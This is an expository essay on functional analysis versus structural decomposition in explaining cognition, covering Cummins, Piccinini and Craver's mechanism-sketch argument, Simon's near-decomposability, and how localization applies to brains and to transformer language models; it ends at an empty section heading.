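# Functional and structural decomposition in explaining cognition, and when localization is justified

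## Analysing a capacity and analysing the system that has it

Psychologists, neuroscientists and researchers who study artificial neural networks try to explain cognitive capacities, such as a person's ability to recognise a face or a language model's ability to complete a sum. They can divide the capacity into simpler capacities, or divide the system that has it into parts. Much research combines these approaches by assuming that each simpler capacity belongs to a separate part. Researchers have long disputed whether that assumption is true of brains and what evidence could settle the question, and they now dispute the same about neural networks.

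The philosopher Robert Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000), uses school arithmetic to show that the steps into which a capacity divides need not correspond to parts of the system that has it. To multiply 27 by 32 on paper, a person multiplies 2 by 7, carries the 1, and works through the remaining digits to get 54 and 810, then adds these column by column to get 864. The capacity to multiply 27 by 32 therefore divides into small multiplications and additions performed in the right order. But the whole person multiplies 2 by 7, and so far as anyone knows, no part of the person has that function.

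In a factory assembly line, by contrast, each station performs one simple task, and the line can make its product because the stations can do their tasks and pass the work along in a set order. A list of the simpler capacities is therefore also a list of parts. Cummins remarks that this match is common in artefacts because it makes faults easier to find and repair. Nobody designed the brain to be easy to repair, and he expects that computers, and probably brains, have components whose capacities do not appear in any analysis of what the whole can do.

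A capacity, in this sense, is something a system can do under suitable conditions. A system can have a capacity without exercising it, just as dry salt is soluble because it would dissolve in water. Some capacities, such as multiplication, are easy to specify, but others, such as understanding Chinese, are hard to specify even before anyone tries to explain them.

Functional analysis divides a capacity into simpler sub-capacities, organised so that exercising them together amounts to exercising the original one. It does not specify what performs them. A program or flow chart must be able to express the organisation. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) gives the example of someone who knows nothing about cookery but bakes cakes by following a recipe whose instructions require no special skill. The whole cook does the stirring, and the recipe explains the baking without describing the cook's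 anatomy. According to the same paper, an analysis explains more when the sub-capacities are much simpler than the capacity and different in kind from it, because the organisation then accounts for more of the capacity. Analysing the noise of the circulatory system into the noises of its parts, for example, explains very little.

Structural decomposition divides the system itself into physical or architectural parts, such as brain areas, neurons or the layers of a network. In living things it sometimes corresponds to a functional analysis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives colour vision as an example. The retina has three kinds of cone cell, whose pigments respond differently to different wavelengths, and connections within the retina combine their responses into a distinctive signal. Biologists can in turn explain a pigment's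 response by the capacities of its molecules. Cummins holds that a complete theory must end with sub-capacities that the system's make-up explains, though philosophers disagree about whether a functional analysis explains anything before it reaches that point.

In *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology*, the psychologist Anthony Atkinson (1998) distinguishes three kinds of analysis. Capacity analysis divides what a whole system does into other things that the whole system does, as a recipe does. Functional analysis describes what the system's components do and in what order, without specifying what they are made of. Structural analysis identifies the material components. Cummins's "functional analysis" is therefore Atkinson's capacity analysis. Atkinson uses "functional analysis" for the boxes and arrows that psychologists draw to represent processing inside the head.

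One of Atkinson's examples is the ability to repeat speech immediately after hearing it. Psychologists have proposed three routes from ear to mouth, one of which has four operations: extracting speech sounds from the sound wave, registering a familiar word, converting its heard form into a spoken form, and segmenting that form into individual sounds. The diagram shows each operation as a box. Atkinson insists that the boxes are units defined by what they do, rather than places in the brain, and that a single box may correspond to widely scattered tissue.

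### Two ways to multiply

A capacity usually has more than one possible functional analysis, so researchers need evidence about which one describes a given system. Cummins imagines two machines that each take a pair of numerals and return the product. One uses the partial-products method taught in school. The other adds repeatedly, so it computes 27 times 32 by adding up thirty-two 27s. The machines give the same answers but take different amounts of time. The repeated adder takes twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12. The partial-products machine slows down only when the multiplier gains a digit, so it takes about the same time for 12 and 24 and next slows down at 100.

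Cummins calls the steady slowing of the repeated adder the "linearity effect". It is a side effect of how that machine multiplies, so we can use it to distinguish the two analyses even when both predict the same answers.

Side effects can mislead, however. Cummins adds a third machine, which computes products, calculates how long a repeated adder would have taken, and delays its answers to match. An investigator might expose it by disabling the timer while leaving the multiplier intact, or by feeding it numbers so large that calculating the delay itself takes too long. Psychologists have had a similar dispute over why people take longer to imagine turning an object through a larger angle. The extra time could be a by-product of rotating something picture-like in the mind, or people could be using a separate capacity to estimate how long a real rotation would take.

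Even sound timing evidence bears on the functional analysis but does not establish the system's structure. A system that works by repeated addition might contain a unit that only adds, or a general-purpose processor that also does many other things, and both could produce the same response times.

### The localization assumption

Localization assigns a sub-capacity to a particular part or set of parts. The localization assumption is the general claim that each sub-capacity maps onto a distinct part of the system. The computer scientist Andreas Schierwagen (2012), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, writes the idea out in symbols. Let P(S) stand for the statement that system S has a certain capacity. A functional analysis replaces it with a set of simpler statements joined by "and":

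P(S) = P₁(S) ∧ P₂(S) ∧ … ∧ Pₙ(S)

Every statement on the right is still about S, the whole system. Localization adds that each of these properties is identical to a property of some component Sⱼ:

Pᵢ(S) = Pₖ(Sⱼ)

For the person multiplying 27 by 32, the first equation holds but the second, so far as anyone knows, does not. Both hold for the assembly line. Joining sub-capacities with "and" does not specify their order, so Schierwagen lists the sequence of steps as a separate requirement. A factory with the right stations in the wrong order would not make its product. The second equation also allows two sub-capacities to share a component, whereas the strict localization assumption gives each its own.

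Researchers differ in how much weight they put on the idea. Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, follows the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson in treating it as a heuristic, a working guess that guides the search for a mechanism. Schierwagen replies that most cognitive scientists regard it as indispensable. In AI research it has become close to a standard for judging systems. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), the more extensively a system supports localisation, the greater its mechanistic interpretability, meaning the more its behaviour can be explained from its internal workings. Researchers can still learn something when a heuristic fails, but under this standard a system that works well without localised parts simply scores badly.

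A claim that some part performs some sub-capacity can also be weak or strong. The weakest version is that the part contributes to the sub-capacity. A person's left kidney contributes to clearing waste from the blood, even though, as Cummins points out, the right kidney would normally manage alone. He mentions mechanisms duplicated across the two halves of the brain as a less obvious case.

Selectivity means that the part matters to this sub-capacity and not to others. Exclusivity means that no other part does the same work. A front-door button that only rings the bell is selective, but it is not exclusive if a second button at the back door rings the same bell. If a camper's only cutting tool is a knife that also spreads butter, the knife is exclusive for cutting but not selective. The full localization assumption requires both properties for every sub-capacity on the list.

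Published definitions do not always make clear which strength is meant. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses "functional specialization" for cases where a function consistently recruits only a sub-component of the system, a condition the camper's knife would meet. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf is stricter, holding that localization requires a one-to-one mapping. He argues that if the regions that perform two functions overlap, it may be impossible to change one function without changing the other, which casts doubt on whether they are distinct mechanisms at all. A commentary on *Integrative Modeling and the Role of Neural Constraints* disagrees, partly over what counts as a part. It objects that Weiskopf takes the parts to be anatomical regions, when he would need to show that networks of regions overlap.

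The three strengths also call for different tests. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, define three scores for a component and a behaviour:

- Necessity is the share of performance that the network loses when researchers knock the component out.
- Sufficiency is the share that survives when they knock out everything else.
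- Specificity is the size of the component's effect on the behaviour, divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and on a set of comparison behaviours.

If either of two kidneys could do all the filtering the body needs, each would score about 0 for necessity and about 1 for sufficiency. A part can therefore contribute despite a low necessity score, and a high sufficiency score doesn't rule out another part doing the same work. Specificity is the natural measure of selectivity, but it depends on which behaviours are compared, so a component can look highly specific because nobody measured the other things it does.

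### How the assumption can fail

One part may serve many sub-capacities. Atkinson's examples are the human tongue, which is used in eating, tasting and talking, and birds' wings, which regulate temperature as well as enabling flight. A commentary on *The embodied brain* uses the term "pluripotency" for one brain region's participation in several cognitive functions.

Many parts may also share one sub-capacity. They may do the work jointly, like rowers in a boat, so that the group has the sub-capacity but no single part does. Or they may be able to substitute for one another, as kidneys can. The same commentary describes degeneracy, in which different regions take over a function after damage to the area that had been performing it. The distinction between joint work and substitution matters for experiments because removing a part that works jointly with others impairs performance at once,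 while removing one that others can replace may have no visible effect.

Finally, the functional analysis itself may be wrong. An engineer who looks inside the repeated-addition machine for the part that multiplies 2 by 7 will not find one, because the machine never performs that step. Its parts may still be as neatly separated as the stations on an assembly line. The same caution applies to a language model that adds two numbers, since it may not use the method taught in school.

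Atkinson warns against a common form of the mistake, assuming without evidence that there is a box for every capacity. People can perceive espresso machines, coffee cups and cakes, but abundant evidence shows that they do not have a separate perceptual system for each. *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* similarly lists terms from recent brain research papers, including humor, love, volition, moral judgment and disgust, and asks whether they all correspond to independent functions.

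This last kind of failure can be mistaken for the others. The brain-imaging researcher Todd Constable notes in *Structure–function relationships across scales* (2026) that different tasks often activate overlapping regions in brain scans, and that some researchers take this as a sign that the functional labels are wrong. A region that seems to serve five sub-capacities on one list might serve only one on a better list. Until researchers have independent reasons to accept the list, evidence that a part does many things is also evidence that they may have misdescribed what it does.

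### Parts of brains and parts of language models

The brain's main working cells are neurons, which signal to one another mostly across junctions called synapses. Even a fly's brain has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million chemical synapses, according to a complete wiring diagram that Constable describes. Anatomists group neurons into areas, originally by cell type and density, as in Korbinian Brodmann's early map. Current atlases of the human brain most commonly have between 100 and 400 regions, though some have as many as 5,000, and researchers have not agreed on a standard atlas for any species. A single region may hold tens of millions of neurons, and Constable stresses that they do not all do the same thing, so saying that a function "is in" an area averages over their differences.

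A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. Nearly all the well-known ones are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represent each token as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the list at each position separately. A "neuron" in a language model is usually one unit inside an MLP. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, so it only loosely resembles a biological neuron. The model's weights are numbers set during training that stay the same from one input to the next, while its activations are computed afresh for each input.

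Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the list they receive. They add to it. Writing h for the running list at a position, which researchers call the residual stream, each layer computes

new h = old h + attention output + MLP output

where the attention output is itself the sum of what the layer's heads produce. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore break the model's internal state into additive contributions from individual components. This is a great convenience, and it makes a transformer look more like an assembly line than a brain does. But a sum of contributions is not yet a division of labour. Each component reads what earlier components have written, so what it adds depends on what they did, and nothing in the equation requires a component to make the same kind of contribution on every input.

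Researchers cannot yet record every neuron in a human brain at once, but if they have a language model's files, they can read and change any of its weights and activations. They commonly use two interventions. Ablation removes or neutralises a component, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average, to see how the output changes. Activation patching runs the model on one input but replaces a component's activations with those from another input, to see how much of the difference between the two outputs passes through that component.

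## Arguments over whether an explanation of a capacity must name parts

Philosophers disagree about whether a functional analysis is enough to explain a capacity or whether the explanation must also name the parts responsible for it. Jerry Fodor and Robert Cummins are the best-known defenders of the view that psychologists can explain capacities in psychological terms. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that explanations in those terms are incomplete accounts of mechanisms. Their argument supports a weaker conclusion than localization.

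### The case for explaining without parts

Someone who looks at a bright light and then at a wall may see an afterimage, a patch of colour that seems to lie on the wall and to shrink as they walk towards it. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (Weiskopf, 2011) describes Cummins's analysis of this effect. In this analysis, people can tell whether an object is in view, determine its distance and the size of its image on the retina, and compute its apparent size from these. As they approach the wall, the afterimage covers the same area of the retina but the distance to the wall falls, so the computed size falls too. The explanation names no part of the visual system, and it would apply equally to a robot that computed size in the same way.

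A function is multiply realisable when systems built differently can share it. Fodor used this idea in 1974 to argue for the autonomy of sciences such as psychology. According to *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025), defenders of autonomy hold that functional relationships carry over between systems more reliably than structural ones do, which gives psychologists a reason to describe function separately from structure.

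In *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, Weiskopf separates two meanings of "autonomy". In the first, psychology is autonomous if psychologists are free to divide the mind into stores and processes that appear in no neuroscientist's model. In the second, it is autonomous if its models are sufficient to explain psychological phenomena without help from neuroscience. Someone could accept that psychologists may choose their own categories and still doubt that the resulting models explain anything.

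The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected that multiple realisation undermines generalisation. His example was jade, a name that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Both are tough and scatter green light in similar ways, but they have different causal powers, so tests on jadeite are a poor guide to nephrite. How much this matters depends on the generalisation. A repeated adder made of gears would wear out differently from one made of transistors, but both would show the linearity effect, because repeated addition produces it. Rumana notes that parts can also be more stable objects of study than functions, since one brain region may take part in different functions at different times.

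Cummins limited autonomy by requiring that an analysis end in sub-capacities that the system's make-up explains. Otherwise, he says, we have no reason to suppose that the analysis describes the capacity as that system has it. For example, someone may work out one method for recovering the layout of a room from the images on two retinas, but the brain may use another. A successful analysis would be evidence of the brain's design if psychologists knew that only one design could produce the effects they observe, but Cummins points out that they do not know this. "No reason" still seems too strong, because the response times of his own multiplying machines are evidence about their method even before anyone looks inside. That evidence does not rule out other methods, however, and Piccinini and Craver use this point in their argument.

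### Piccinini and Craver's argument

A mechanistic explanation names a system's parts, what they do and how they are organised. Povich's *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology* gives the example of how connections between neurons strengthen during learning. The sending neuron releases glutamate, a chemical that binds to receptors on the receiving neuron and opens a channel. A magnesium ion blocks the channel until the receiving neuron is active. Then the ion leaves and calcium flows in, setting off a chain of reactions that produces more receptors of another type, so later signals have a stronger effect.

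A mechanism sketch is an explanation of this kind with gaps in it. Where the finished version would name magnesium and calcium, the sketch has an empty box or a filler word such as "process" or "regulate". Piccinini and Craver's argument, which *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* (2022) quotes at length, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Psychologists explain capacities by functional analysis.
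2. Functional analyses are mechanism sketches.
3. Mechanism sketches are incomplete mechanistic explanations.
4. Therefore psychological explanations are mechanistic explanations, though incomplete ones.

Most people in the debate accept the first premise, and the third is close to a definition, so the argument depends on the claim that functional analyses are mechanism sketches.

Piccinini and Craver defend that claim partly by pointing out that function and structure constrain each other. Suppose a psychologist proposes that people keep beliefs and desires in separate stores. Any mechanism that does this must distinguish the two kinds of representation and transform each in the right way. Not every structure can do that, so the proposal gives some information about the mechanism. Povich observes that, by this reasoning, an explanation seems to count as mechanistic if it provides information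 about a mechanism, whatever vocabulary it uses. That standard is easy to meet. A contract for a bridge that must carry forty tonnes restricts what engineers can build, but few people would call it an incomplete drawing of the bridge.

Their other defence is that two theories can propose different internal workings and still make all the same predictions about behaviour. Cummins cites a proof that for any parser (a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences) written in a certain programming language, someone can build a neural network that produces the same parses. Nobody could tell from the parses alone which of the two was at work. Piccinini and Craver conclude that unless a theory also has to fit the facts about components, nobody can distinguish an explanation from a model that merely predicts well. They add that if a sub-capacity is a real part of the capacity and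 not an arbitrary division of it, specific components or configurations of components must exhibit it.

### Replies to the argument

Weiskopf argues that an analysis that names no parts can do more than redescribe the capacity or guess at how it might work. A guess becomes an account of how something actually works when enough evidence supports it, and psychologists can gather evidence about sub-capacities directly. If they propose, for example, that a child divides numbers by copying, multiplying and adding, they can look for separate evidence that the child has those abilities and uses them when dividing.

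He also holds that a well-supported model may contain elements that match no part of the system. One of the models he discusses is an equation by the psychologist Amos Tversky for how similar two things seem:

Sim(a, b) = αf(a ∩ b) − βf(a − b) − γf(b − a)

Here a and b are the sets of features that someone associates with two categories, such as bats and birds. The function f measures how much a set of features counts, and α, β and γ are weights. Similarity rises with features that both categories have, such as wings, and falls with features that only one has, such as fur or feathers. Weiskopf suggests that psychologists could read the equation as describing three comparisons that people make, and test this by varying the features and tracking people's similarity ratings. The equation doesn't require three brain areas, one for each term. But a single process that arrived at the same total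 would produce the same ratings, so Piccinini and Craver could fairly ask for evidence that people make three comparisons.

David Barrett replies that behaviour provides evidence beyond the answers people give. Side effects, such as the steady slowing of someone who works by repeated addition, can give psychologists adequate grounds for accepting an analysis even if they know nothing about the neurology. A reader commenting on an early draft of Piccinini and Craver's paper, under the post *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, cited Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's model of how people solve puzzles in which letters stand for digits. The commenter put the accuracy of its predictions at around 90%. Such accuracy about complex behaviour would be a striking accident if the model had nothing right. The commenter conceded that a pure analysis of the task explains only its stages, their order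 and the result.

Lawrence Shapiro's reply uses Saul Sternberg's 1960s memory experiment. As Rumana recounts it, Sternberg gave participants a list of numbers, made them wait, and then presented a test number. They pulled one lever if the number had been on the list and another if it had not. They might have searched the remembered list only until they found a match, or checked the whole list every time.

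These methods should produce different response times. If a list has n items and a match is equally likely at any position, a search that stops at the match needs (n + 1)/2 checks on average when the test number is on the list, and n checks when it is not. For six items, the averages are 3.5 and 6, so people should say "yes" faster than "no". A search that always covers the whole list needs n checks either way. Sternberg found that "yes" and "no" answers took equally long, and concluded that people check every item even after finding a match.

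Shapiro argues that this fully answers the question of why "yes" answers are not faster, and that knowing which neurons did the checking would add nothing. He seems right about that question, provided Sternberg's account of the search is true. Equal times do not by themselves show that people check items one after another. Sternberg also found that responses slowed steadily as lists grew longer, which supports that idea. But a process that compared the test number with every item at once, and ran more slowly on longer lists, could produce both results. Evidence about components might help decide between these accounts, even if the finished explanation did not mention any components.

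Barberis (2013), in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, questions whether leaving out parts is a defect. Scientists often have to give up some detail to make a model cover more systems. If generality is a virtue in mechanistic explanation, a functional analysis is not unsatisfactory just because it omits detail to gain generality. If generality is not a virtue there, functional analysis has different aims, and it is hard to see why it should count as a type of mechanistic explanation. Povich allows that mechanists could accept some functional analyses as complete mechanism schemata, which are abstract descriptions that leave out only irrelevant details. This answers Barberis, but mechanists must then give up the claim that every functional analysis is an unfinished sketch.

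Weiskopf has also argued that the demand for more detail would never end. If a model is incomplete until someone explains how each of its elements works, then that explanation is incomplete too, and so on. Povich replies that mechanists need only identify what fills each role, not explain how it does so. He thinks that identifying these parts still makes a model more powerful, because researchers can then answer more questions about what would happen under different conditions and intervene in more ways.

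*Psychology and Neuroscience* objects to how both sides have argued. Piccinini and Craver set out to show what functional analyses are, but their reasons concern what functional analyses ought to be. Perhaps psychologists ought to intend the boxes in their diagrams to stand for neural structures, because their theories would then have better support, but it does not follow that they do intend this. Critics who defend the explanatory value of functional analysis make the same mistake if they think that its value settles what psychologists are doing.

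The paper proposes checking whether psychologists have replaced functional terms with names of neural structures over time. Catherine Stinson has described cases from research on attention and memory in which they have not, though *Psychology and Neuroscience* points out that someone may intend to refer to a neural structure without naming it. The objection works against a claim about psychologists' practice. It has less force if Piccinini and Craver's claim is about which functional analyses succeed as explanations, because that claim should be defended with reasons about what makes an explanation good.

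The same paper also limits the argument to analyses that assign sub-capacities to parts. An analysis that assigns every sub-capacity to the whole person, as with the cook and the recipe, is a different type of explanation. The argument could therefore show at most that diagrams of boxes inside the head are mechanism sketches.

### Single episodes and the nature of tasks

Rumana accepts that the argument fails for explanations of general types of behaviour. An account of how people search short lists may hold for many people whose brains differ in detail, which is a good reason to leave those differences out. This reason does not apply to an explanation of why one participant pulled the left lever on one occasion, because that explanation does not have to hold for anyone else.

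Rumana also thinks the mechanism-sketch argument holds only for full explanations of single episodes, which must include parts because parts make a difference to what happens. A full explanation of Socrates' death, for example, has to include everything that made a difference to it, while an explanation of why he died rather than lived can simply cite the poison in his drink. Shapiro's question about Sternberg's participants is of the second kind. It asks why their response times followed one pattern and not another, so a fact about the order of operations can answer it. Rumana's restriction saves the argument, but the argument then applies to little of experimental psychology. As she says, experimental psychologists generally try to explain correlations across many responses, and few would attempt a complete account of one pull of a lever.

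Rumana argues that even for single episodes, a functional analysis may include the task, which no mechanism contains. In Sternberg's experiment, marks on paper form digits, the digits denote numbers, and the test number either belongs to the list or does not. Together with the instructions, this makes one lever correct. The participant registers the marks, represents the numbers, works out whether the test number was on the list, reaches a verdict and pulls a lever. According to Rumana, functional analysis matches the steps in the task to the steps in the participant that register them, and so explains how the participant gets the answer right. The participant's steps may also be finer than the task's. The task does not require searching the whole list, because someone who stopped at a match would give the same answers, so Sternberg needed response times to discover which search people use.

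Whether this makes functional analysis a separate kind of explanation depends on what makes a response correct. Some philosophers would say that correctness depends on what a mechanism does, or on what natural selection shaped it to do. Tasks then add nothing to mechanisms, and Rumana thinks this view gives us strong reason to accept the argument. On a second view, the situation and the instructions fix the correct response independently of the participant's mechanism. Functional analysis then depends on something outside the mechanism, and the argument fails. Rumana prefers the second view, but she defends only the conditional claim that the outcome of the dispute depends on whether it is true. Holders of this view must accept the existence of abstract things such as numbers, propositions and perhaps norms of accuracy, which many philosophers of science are reluctant to do.

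### Realisation, explanation and localization

Three claims in this debate are easy to confuse. The first, and least controversial, is that something physical realises each sub-capacity. The second is that a complete explanation must cite whatever realises each sub-capacity, which Piccinini and Craver assert and their critics deny. The third, the localization assumption, is that each sub-capacity has its own distinct part.

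Write Rᵢ for the set of parts whose activity realises the sub-capacity Pᵢ. To say that every sub-capacity has a physical realisation is to say that none of these sets is empty. To demand that explanations cite parts is to demand that they list the members of each set. Localization requires that the sets do not overlap:

Rᵢ ∩ Rⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j

Every set could have members, and an explanation could list them all, while R₁ and R₂ were the same set.

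In an ordinary computer programmed to do Sternberg's task, a single processor might compare the numbers, keep track of its place in the list and select the response. An engineer could explain the machine by naming the processor and the memory, describing what each does, and setting out the order in which instructions and data pass between them. That explanation would include everything Piccinini and Craver ask for, even though the same processor does both the comparing and the selecting.

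Localization also does not settle whether explanations must cite parts. Suppose each station on an assembly line has one job, and a customer asks why painted models take a day longer than unpainted ones. The answer is that the paint has to dry, and the customer does not need to know which station applies it.

Barberis reports that Piccinini and Craver allow the neural basis of a functional component to be too diffuse to localise, and Povich adds that on their view a part need not have well-defined boundaries. Weiskopf objects that such loosely defined parts make it hard to say where a mechanism begins and ends. Povich answers that brain imaging guided by cognitive models can ease the practical difficulty. But the more loosely mechanists define a part, the easier it is to name parts without finding any division of labour among them. Whether a particular brain or network has a separate part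 for each sub-capacity depends on how that system is organised, which no general requirement on explanations can establish.

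## When a system can be divided into parts with separate jobs

Researchers can study a system one part at a time if its parts affect one another only weakly. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. The components within each part interact much more strongly with one another than with the components of other parts.

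Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Inside, well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles in each room will nearly match within hours, but the rooms will take days to match one another. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and the other rooms affect it later only through their overall temperatures. One thermometer per room is then enough to follow the whole building over the long run.

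On this account, elements form a part because of how strongly they interact. In most physical systems, things that interact strongly are also close together, but Simon pointed out that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances. A nearly separate part of a brain could therefore be scattered across it.

### Four units in two pairs

Suppose a system has four units, each with a value that drifts towards the values of the others. Units 1 and 2 form one pair, and units 3 and 4 form another. The coupling, or strength of connection, is 1 within a pair and ε between units in different pairs. Unit 1 then changes at the rate

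dx₁/dt = (x₂ − x₁) + ε(x₃ − x₁) + ε(x₄ − x₁)

and the other units follow the same rule. Subtracting unit 2's equation from unit 1's gives the gap within the pair, which after time t has shrunk to e^(−(2 + 2ε)t) of its original size. Averaging the equations for each pair gives the gap between the two averages, which shrinks to e^(−4εt) of its original size. With ε = 0.01 the two rates are 2.02 and 0.04, so each pair settles about fifty times faster than the system as a whole.

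If the units start at 100, 60, 40 and 0, the pairs initially average 80 and 20. At time 2 the values are about 78.0, 77.3, 22.7 and 22.0. Each pair has almost settled, and a prediction that ignored the influence of the other pair would be wrong about the averages by only 2.3. By time 100 the averages are 50.5 and 49.5, but that prediction would still be 80 and 20. Even then, the first pair responds only to the second pair's average, so starting units 3 and 4 at 20 each, instead of 40 and 0, would not change the first pair's values.

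The division into pairs fails as the coupling between them rises:

| Coupling between pairs (ε) | Time for gap within a pair to halve | Time for gap between pairs to halve | First pair's average at time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | never | 80.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 17.3 | 77.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.7 | 63.5 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 50.0 |

When ε is 1, each unit is connected to the other pair's units as strongly as to its own partner, and the system's behaviour gives no basis for pairing the units one way rather than another.

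Many weak connections can have the same effect as a few strong ones. If there are 500 pairs instead of two, with a coupling of only 0.01 between units in different pairs, each unit has 998 outside connections with a combined strength of 9.98, compared with 1 for the connection to its partner. Gaps within pairs shrink at a rate of 11.98 and gaps between pairs at a rate of 10, so the pairs no longer settle noticeably sooner than the whole system.

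Near-decomposability does not show what job each part has, or even whether the jobs differ, since both pairs in the example do the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports a related objection from Carl Craver, that the strength of interactions does not show which ones matter to what the mechanism is doing. The wire from a thermostat to a boiler carries very little energy compared with the pipes, but the house can't hold a steady temperature without it. To divide a system into parts with separate jobs, researchers therefore need to specify the capacity they want to explain, as well as map the strong and weak connections.

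### The two watchmakers

Simon also argued that evolution should tend to produce nearly decomposable systems. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Phone calls from customers keep interrupting them, and an unfinished assembly falls apart when its maker puts it down. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, so he loses all his work on it when he is interrupted. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses only the unit he is working on.

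Simon supposed that each time a watchmaker adds a part there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption, and estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for Classroom Discussion*, a set of teaching notes on the paper, corrects the arithmetic. If p is the chance of interruption, adding one part takes T = 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and each try requires the maker to have assembled all the earlier parts first. The expected number of steps to assemble k parts is therefore

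Sₖ = T + T·Sₖ₋₁ = T(Tᵏ − 1)/(T − 1)

With p = 0.01, Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps, while Hora needs 1,174 to complete 111 assemblies of ten. The true ratio is about 1,973, which is roughly half Simon's figure but still very large.

Critics have objected that watches do not reproduce and that evolution does not assemble organisms piece by piece. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, reply that Simon's point is about stability. If an organism's parts are nearly independent, one of them can be grown, regulated, damaged or repaired without disturbing the rest.

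The argument from Hora's watches gives good reason to expect separable parts in living things, but weaker reason to expect one part per sub-capacity. Hora's units have to hold together when he puts them down, but they do not each have to perform a recognisable task. One unit might contain half of the winding mechanism and half of the mechanism that moves the hands. The argument also applies poorly to artificial neural networks, because training usually adjusts many weights together rather than joining finished units.

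Simon himself noticed another reason for caution. If some important systems are complex without being hierarchical (built from parts within parts), people may largely fail to observe or understand them, and the world will look more orderly than it is. Saltzer suggests the weather as an example, saying that meteorologists model it as a hierarchy only because this makes the model manageable.

### Wholes that are only sums

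At one extreme, a whole may have no organisation that matters. In *Aggregativity* (1997), the philosopher William Wimsatt analyses emergence as the failure of a property to be a mere sum of what the parts contribute. A property has to meet four conditions to be such a sum, which the Stanford Encyclopedia and Povich and Craver describe in similar terms:

- Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for one another, leaves the property unchanged.
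- Adding or removing parts changes it in proportion.
- Taking the whole apart and putting it back together leaves it unchanged.
- No interaction between the parts affects it.

The weight of a pile of identical bricks meets all four conditions, but few interesting capacities do. In Povich and Craver's example, two stacked toothpicks can catapult a raisin, but only in the right arrangement, and neither toothpick can do it alone.

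A system that is only the sum of its parts is easy to divide, but its parts don't have separate jobs. Each brick in a pile, for example, contributes to the pile's weight in the same way. Localization therefore requires a system with enough organisation for its parts to have different jobs, but not so much interaction between them that nobody can tell the jobs apart.

Wimsatt has also warned that people easily mistake a system for a mere sum of its parts, for instance when they rely on an approximation or test only some ways of dividing it. This mistake is easy to make with a transformer's residual stream because the stream is a sum. But moving a component to another layer would generally change what that component adds. Wimsatt adds that evolved systems in particular may need to be divided in several complementary ways, none of which is sufficient alone.

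### Decomposition and localization as fallible strategies

Scientists rarely know in advance where a system lies between these extremes. Bechtel and Richardson, in *Discovering Complexity*, describe how scientists apply the heuristics of decomposition and localization, revise their first attempts and sometimes give up.

In direct localization, the simplest form of the strategy, scientists attribute an entire activity of the system to one component. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) gives the example of the physician Paul Broca, who in 1861 attributed articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex. Many researchers took Broca to have localized language as a whole. In 1874 Carl Wernicke distinguished several language tasks and assigned them to different areas. This is complex localization, in which several components each perform part of the activity and pass their results to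 the next. Although the first result was too simple, the strategy succeeded here because looking for one place for language led researchers to a better list of what language involves.

Direct localization failed for fermentation as a whole but worked for its steps. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast could turn sugar into alcohol without any living cells, and he credited a single enzyme, which he called zymase. Biochemists eventually found about a dozen enzymes instead of one, each of which speeds up a different reaction in a chain. A list of these enzymes alone would not explain how the reactions depend on one another. An early reaction uses up a helper molecule that the last reaction restores, so if the last reaction stops, the earlier one soon stops too.

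Bechtel calls a mechanism with such feedback an integrated system. His example is a 1991 map of the macaque monkey's visual system by Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen, which has 32 regions and roughly 300 connections, about a third of the possible total. Most of the connections run in both directions. Bechtel argues that although no region works in isolation, the regions still contribute differently, some to processing colour and others to processing shape or movement.

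The parts of an integrated system may also have jobs that nobody would guess from the task. James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed with two weighted arms on a spindle. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and begin to close the steam valve. As the engine slows, they drop and open the valve. Tim van Gelder contrasted this with an imaginary computer that would measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate a correction, and he denied that the governor divides into parts with tasks of this kind. Bechtel replies that the spindle, arms and valve do different jobs, though no part does the computer's comparing or calculating.

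Localization fails more completely when what a system does depends almost entirely on how its parts are organised. Povich and Craver mention regular networks of simple nodes, which have no nearly separate groups of nodes at any level between the single node and the whole network. If every node follows the same rule, the nodes have no distinct jobs to list, so an explanation of what the network can do has to describe the pattern of connections. Mechanists still count such a network as a mechanism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that scientists often have to drop localization once they discover how a mechanism is organised.

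### The holist case and Burnston's reply

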